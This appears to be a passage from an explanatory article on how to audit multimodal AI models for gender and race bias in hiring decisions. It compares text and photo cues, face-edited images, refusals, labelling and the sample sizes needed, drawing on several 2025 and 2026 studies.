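A data audit examines what a model could have learned. For example, a researcher could measure how strongly "engineer" is associated with men in a text collection and in a set of image-text pairs, using the same formula for both. The comparison could show that one source is more skewed than the other, but not how a model trained on this data treats job applicants.

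A model audit measures that treatment directly, but it can't show where the bias came from. If a model favors photos of men, the cause could be captioned pictures, ordinary text or later training. To find out which, researchers have to change something and observe the effect, as in the pronoun-swapping experiment on OLMo 2.

Auditors can also change one part of a finished model. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) describes reducing gender bias in either the image encoder or the text part. In CLIP, changing the image encoder alone closed the gender gap in some tests. In PaliGemma 2, a Google model that takes images and produces text, changing the text part alone nearly did so. These results show where a correction works, which isn't necessarily where the bias started, because a change in one part can compensate for a bias in another.

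The employer needs a model audit, since the applicants will face the model and not its training data.

### Ten versions of one job application

Take gender as the trait. The model reads a CV that doesn't mention gender and decides whether to invite the candidate to an interview. The audit repeats this under six conditions:

| Condition | What the model gets with the CV | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A sentence stating the candidate's gender | Woman, man |
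| Photo | A photo of the candidate | Woman, man |
| Both, agreeing | A sentence and a photo that match | Woman, man |
| Both, conflicting | A sentence and a photo that don't match | Two combinations |
| Neither | Nothing | One |
| Blank image | A plain grey picture | One |

Each CV therefore appears in ten versions. In an invented example, the model invites 52% of the women and 56% of the men when a sentence states their gender, and 50% of the women and 60% of the men when a photo shows it. The gap is 4 percentage points with text and 10 with photos. The main result is the difference between these gaps, 6 points.

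The agreeing and conflicting conditions help to separate the two cues, because every application in them has both a sentence and a photo:

| | Photo of a woman | Photo of a man |
|---|---|---|
| Text says "woman" | 50% | 58% |
| Text says "man" | 52% | 60% |

Changing the photo moves the invitation rate by 8 points whichever sentence goes with it, while changing the sentence moves it by only 2 points, so this model relies mostly on the photo.

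The model might also react to the mismatch itself, in which case both conflicting versions would have lower rates than the table shows. The employer shouldn't dismiss this penalty as an artefact, because a real applicant's appearance may not match what a model expects of their stated gender. Some transgender applicants could face the same penalty.

Testing the same CVs without photos helps to show whether the model favours one group or penalises the other. For example, a model might invite 60% of men and 50% of women when their CVs include photos. If it invites 60% of candidates without photos, adding a photo lowers the rate for women by 10 percentage points and doesn't change the rate for men. If it invites 50% without photos, adding one raises the rate for men instead.

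However, a CV can reveal gender without stating it. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models set in Singapore, found that anonymised CVs still revealed ethnicity through languages and gender through hobbies. The employer can reduce this problem by removing such details or keeping them the same in every version.

The blank image tests whether attaching a picture changes the decision even when the picture shows nobody. It can't replace the condition with only the CV, because blank images reversed some of the gender gaps that Xu and Wang measured.

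Another useful control is to turn the CV itself into an image. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) did this in *PopResume*, using CVs based on US population statistics. They had image-text models score each candidate from 0 to 100, with and without a profile photo on the CV. They then estimated the direct effect of the candidate's gender or race, which excludes any effect through qualifications, name or address. This direct effect was noticeably larger with a photo in 8 of 20 comparisons.

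In the other 12, it didn't, so photos don't always make these models more biased. The photos were also computer-generated, and hairstyle and glasses could vary along with gender and race.

Yu and colleagues also tested text models, but only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, received CVs both as text and as images. Most of their data can therefore show the effect of adding a photo, but not of switching the same model from text to images.

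### Stating a trait and hinting at it

A sentence states the candidate's gender, while a photo only implies it, and this alone could produce different gender gaps for text and images. The text condition should therefore include a second version that only implies gender, for example through a first name.

The choice of demographic cue can strongly affect an audit's results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three text models on advice about health, pay and the law. A name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement signalled the user's race. In eight of nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues produced clear racial gaps in opposite directions. An audit with only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time.

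The researchers also asked the models to infer the user's race. Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 recognised Black users about 99% of the time from a plain statement, but at most 36% of the time from a name. This could easily create a false difference between images and text. Suppose a model lowers the invitation rate by 10 points whenever it recognises that a candidate is Black. If it recognises this from 95% of photos and 20% of names, the gap will be 9.5 points with photos and 2 points with names, even though the model treats the candidates it recognises as Black the same way in both cases.

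An auditor can ask the model, in a separate conversation, what it infers from each photo and name. The answers won't explain every difference in the model's responses. For example, OLMo 2's advice changed with the user's dialect, even though it never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black.

Names also signal class. For this reason, *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of models that make decisions, treats names as only a rough signal of race. Using several names per group helps, but not if most of the names for one group also suggest a poorer background.

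### Editing only the face

Photos convey even more information besides gender than names do. If the women in the photos wear T-shirts and the men wear suits, the audit may measure the effect of clothing rather than gender.

To avoid this, Chen and colleagues started with eight real photographs for each of six jobs: chief executive, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook. They used an AI image editor to make ten versions of each photograph, a woman and a man from each of five racial groups. They told the editor to change the face but keep the background, clothing, pose, expression and approximate age.

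The researchers used the 480 images in three tasks. In the first, models compared two versions of the same photograph and chose who seemed to earn more, who seemed more educated, or whom they would rather approach for directions. In the second, the models estimated one person's salary or education from a list of options. In the third, they recommended a salary based on a job title, a short biography and a photo.

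The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as the people to approach. On income, GPT-5 chose the same group more than 90% of the time in 71% of group pairings. But the prompt asked models to approximate how society judges people, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that reproduces stereotypes when asked, but never uses them otherwise, could give the same answers.

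The salary recommendations are closer to a real decision, and their results are weaker:

| Model | Jobs with a significant effect of race | Jobs with a significant effect of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Of the 36 tests, 13 were significant, while chance alone would produce about two. When the researchers pooled the six jobs, only the effect of race in Llama remained significant. However, the other models may not have treated everyone alike, because effects in opposite directions for different jobs can cancel out in a pooled test.

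The edits changed more than race and gender. By the researchers' measure, the face typically changed about eight times as much as the rest of the picture, but hair and collars sometimes changed too. In about 12% of the images, the expression differed from the most common one among versions of the same photograph. Perceived age may also have changed.

Sometimes the new face didn't match the body. On the study's scale, the gender gap in salary estimates was 0.148 when the edit changed the person's gender and 0.112 when it didn't. So the mismatch may have increased the gap, but it didn't create it.

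As a further check, the researchers edited some of the photographs with a second program, from OpenAI. The overall size of the differences between groups was similar, but their direction was less stable. In 5 of 12 comparisons, the model favoured the same group with both programs' edits in only half of the jobs, the rate expected by chance. An auditor should therefore use at least two editing programs before saying which group a model favours.

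Face-only edits can also hide bias that depends on clothes or hairstyles. A model might treat a man in a suit and a woman in a dress differently even if it ignores their faces. Face-only edits are useful for studying what causes a difference, but to predict how a model will treat real applicants, the employer also needs to test it on ordinary application photos.

Chen and colleagues' study isn't yet a cross-modal audit, because no condition states the person's race and gender in words. An auditor could add such a condition by keeping the job title and biography but replacing each photo with a sentence such as "The candidate is a Black woman".

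### Changing the setting

A result might depend on where the person in the photo is. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContextBias* with four image generators and 92 jobs. They requested images of people in each job with no setting, in a setting that suits the job, and in an unrelated one, such as a doctor exercising in a park. Each job had 18 prompts, and the generators produced 66,240 images in total.

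Gender hardly changed with the setting. About 99% of the nurses were women, and 94 to 100% of the mechanics were men, depending on the generator. So a generator that draws female nurses in a hospital will probably also draw them in a park.

The study also measured how concentrated each visual attribute was, on a scale from 0 (all values are equally common) to 1 (every image has the same value). When all jobs were pooled, the average score rose from 0.45 with no setting to 0.50 in unrelated settings. When the researchers scored each job separately and then averaged the results, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.69.

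An invented example shows how both can happen. With no setting, 90% of doctors wear coats and 90% of farmers wear overalls, and the rest wear T-shirts. In a park, 70% of both groups wear T-shirts:

| Concentration of clothing | No setting | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and farmers pooled | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two jobs | 0.70 | 0.44 |

The clothes in the whole set become more alike, but each job becomes less tied to its usual clothes. An auditor who reported only the figure for the whole set might conclude that the park had strengthened the stereotypes.

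High concentration isn't necessarily harmful. Kolli and colleagues point out that it may reflect how a job really looks, as when images show welders wearing gloves.

These results are for image generators, so they don't show that a chat model's hiring decisions would be equally stable. The employer can test this by changing the background in each candidate's photo, using, for example, an office, a garden and a plain wall. If the gap appears only with the garden background, the finding applies only to photos taken in gardens.

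### Scores, refusals and labels

A ten-point difference in invitation rates means ten more invitations per 100 applications, whether the model was given a sentence or a photo. Using this measure in both halves of the audit avoids the rescaling problems that arise when researchers compare word embeddings with counts of faces.

The image and text audits should also compare the same number of groups. *AgentFairBench* warns that researchers can mistake noise for bias when they compare spreads over different numbers of groups. If all groups have the same true rate, the gap that chance produces between the highest and lowest measured rates is, on average, about 2.7 times as large with ten groups as with two.

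An audit should record refusals separately from rejections. If a model invites 40 of 100 women, rejects 40 and refuses to decide on 20, the invitation rate is 50% among the 80 it decided on. Counting all the refusals as rejections gives 40%, and counting them as invitations gives 60%. If the conclusion holds under both counts, refusals can't explain it.

In Chen and colleagues' comparisons of two people, 19% of the pairs were excluded, mostly because of explicit refusals. For the question about whom to approach, 35% were excluded, and the share of usable answers differed between racial groups by about 11%. Results based only on the remaining answers could therefore be skewed.

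*FairLens* (2026), which tests high-stakes decisions based on photos, combines multiple-choice questions with open ones, such as a request for a recruiter's note about the candidate. Models that reliably decline to answer the multiple-choice questions can still reason from a person's appearance when they answer the open ones.

People should check any labels that software assigns. For *ContextBias*, three people labelled 1,200 images. Their agreement score was 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and the software's agreement with them was 0.82. Chen and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to check that the edited faces showed the intended race and gender. It matched 98% of the labels, but GPT-4o and the image editor may both associate each group with the same typical appearance.

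Judging a story is harder than labelling clothes. Four people who read Xu and Wang's stories had agreement scores of about 0.7 on questions such as which character had higher status. Two language models matched the majority in 69 to 86% of cases, depending on the question. An audit should report these disagreements and repeat the analysis without the disputed cases to see if the conclusion changes.

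Xu and Wang also compared stories about a woman and a man with stories about two women or two men. One character had higher status in 46% of the mixed pairs, 48% of the female pairs and 51% of the male pairs. So a difference in status alone isn't evidence of gender bias. The employer can use a similar control by attaching photos of two different women to the same CV. If the gap between the two women is as large as the gap between women and men, the model may be responding to something other than gender.

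The audit should report results for combinations of traits. In Chen and colleagues' income task, versions showing Black women often lost to versions showing every other group. Separate averages for women and for Black people would understate this disadvantage. The effects of a single trait can also cancel out. In 6 of Yu and colleagues' 120 tests, a trait's direct effect and its indirect effect through qualifications, names or addresses went in opposite directions, leaving almost no overall gap.

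### How many answers the audit needs

Suppose the employer wants to detect a gap between invitation rates of 50% and 60%. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The result is

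7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 384.2, or 385 after rounding up

This is enough to detect the gap in photos alone. To show that the gap is ten points larger with photos than with text, the audit has to compare four rates, and each adds uncertainty. If the rates are 50% and 50% with text, and 50% and 60% with photos, the calculation becomes

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 780

The employer needs about 780 answers in each of the four conditions, or 3,120 in total. Measuring the gap in photos alone would take 770, and testing all ten versions of the application would take 7,800.

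Detecting smaller gaps takes far more data. A gap of two points, about the size of the largest in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, takes about 9,800 answers per condition. That audit used more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each model.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but an auditor will usually reuse photos. If each photo appears ten times, and a tenth of the variation in answers comes from the choice of photo, the audit needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many answers, or about 1,480 per condition. Adding photos is therefore better than asking about the same ones again. Using the same CVs in every condition can reduce the number of answers needed, because it removes differences between CVs from the comparison.

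An audit that collects 780 answers for each of ten combinations of race and gender, in each of two modalities, collects 15,600 answers in total. Even if the model treats all ten groups alike, about two of the 45 possible pairs of groups will look significantly different at the 5% level by chance. The auditor should choose the main comparisons in advance and correct for the number of tests.

An audit's design can change its conclusion. According to a review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the 36 comparisons planned for *The Audit Decides the Verdict* remained significant after correction. The choice between rating and ranking applications had about as large an effect as the candidates' perceived demographics.

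### Objections to labelling people by appearance

An audit with photos has to sort people, or at least faces, into groups. A model that screens photos can treat applicants differently because of how they look, even if it has no information about how they identify. Perceived gender or race is the relevant trait for testing this, as long as the audit labels it as perceived. Many people object that nobody can tell a stranger's gender or race by looking, which is a good reason not to use such labels to say who someone is.

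The categories are a harder problem because most audits offer only "woman" and "man" and a short list of races, so they can't detect bias against people who don't fit. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that such closed lists don't capture the full range of human identity, and that perceptions vary between people and cultures.

Auditors need categories to compare how a model treats different groups, but they can add new ones. Chen and colleagues added 36 androgynous faces in a pilot. Models estimated higher salaries for men than for androgynous people, while the gap between men and women was smaller and not clearly different from zero. An audit of only men and women would have missed the larger gap. The pilot is too small to show how general this result is, and it tested appearance, not gender identity.

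Using real photographs also raises the question of consent, because someone whose photograph is online hasn't necessarily agreed to let researchers change their apparent race or have a model guess their income. Generated faces avoid this problem, and Kolli and colleagues note that their study involved no identifiable people, but the generator may add stereotypes of its own. Paying volunteers for photos and asking how they identify would solve both problems, but would cost more. It would also let the auditor compare how people identify with how they are perceived.

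An audit can also repeat the harm it is meant to measure, for instance by asking a model which of two faces looks richer. Hirota and colleagues avoided such questions by presenting the photo as the user's and asking for something unrelated. They left out age because some differences by age are reasonable, such as giving a child a simpler explanation.

These replies work best for perceived gender and, with more caution, for perceived race. They don't work for traits that a photo rarely shows. Many disabilities are invisible, and an auditor who signals class with worn clothes or a shabby room is testing a stereotype of poverty. For these traits, auditing only the text may be better than inventing a visual sign.

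### What "biased in images only" can mean

Suppose the employer collects 385 answers per condition and gets the invented results from earlier, a gap of 4 points with text and 10 with photos:

| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gap with text | 4 points | −3 to 11 |
| Gap with photos | 10 points | 3 to 17 |
| Difference between the gaps | 6 points | −4 to 16 |

Only the gap with photos is statistically significant, which supports the claim that the model favours men when it sees these photos. The results don't show that the model treats women and men equally in text, because the text gap could be as large as 11 points. They also don't show that photos make the model more biased, because the difference between the two gaps could be zero.

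If more data made the difference clear, the employer could report that, for these CVs and photos, this version of the model favoured men by about six points more when a photo showed gender than when a sentence stated it. If a first name produced the same gap as the photo, the gap would probably come from implying gender instead of stating it, not from using an image. If the gap disappeared when the photos differed only in the face, the likely cause would be clothing, hair or background.

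Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the model learned the bias from pictures, because the association could still come from the language model's training text.

The employer may be able to act on the result without knowing the cause. If ordinary application photos reliably widen the gap, leaving them out should narrow it, whether the model was responding to faces or to suits. The gap found with text alone would remain, and the CVs would still include the applicants' names and hobbies.
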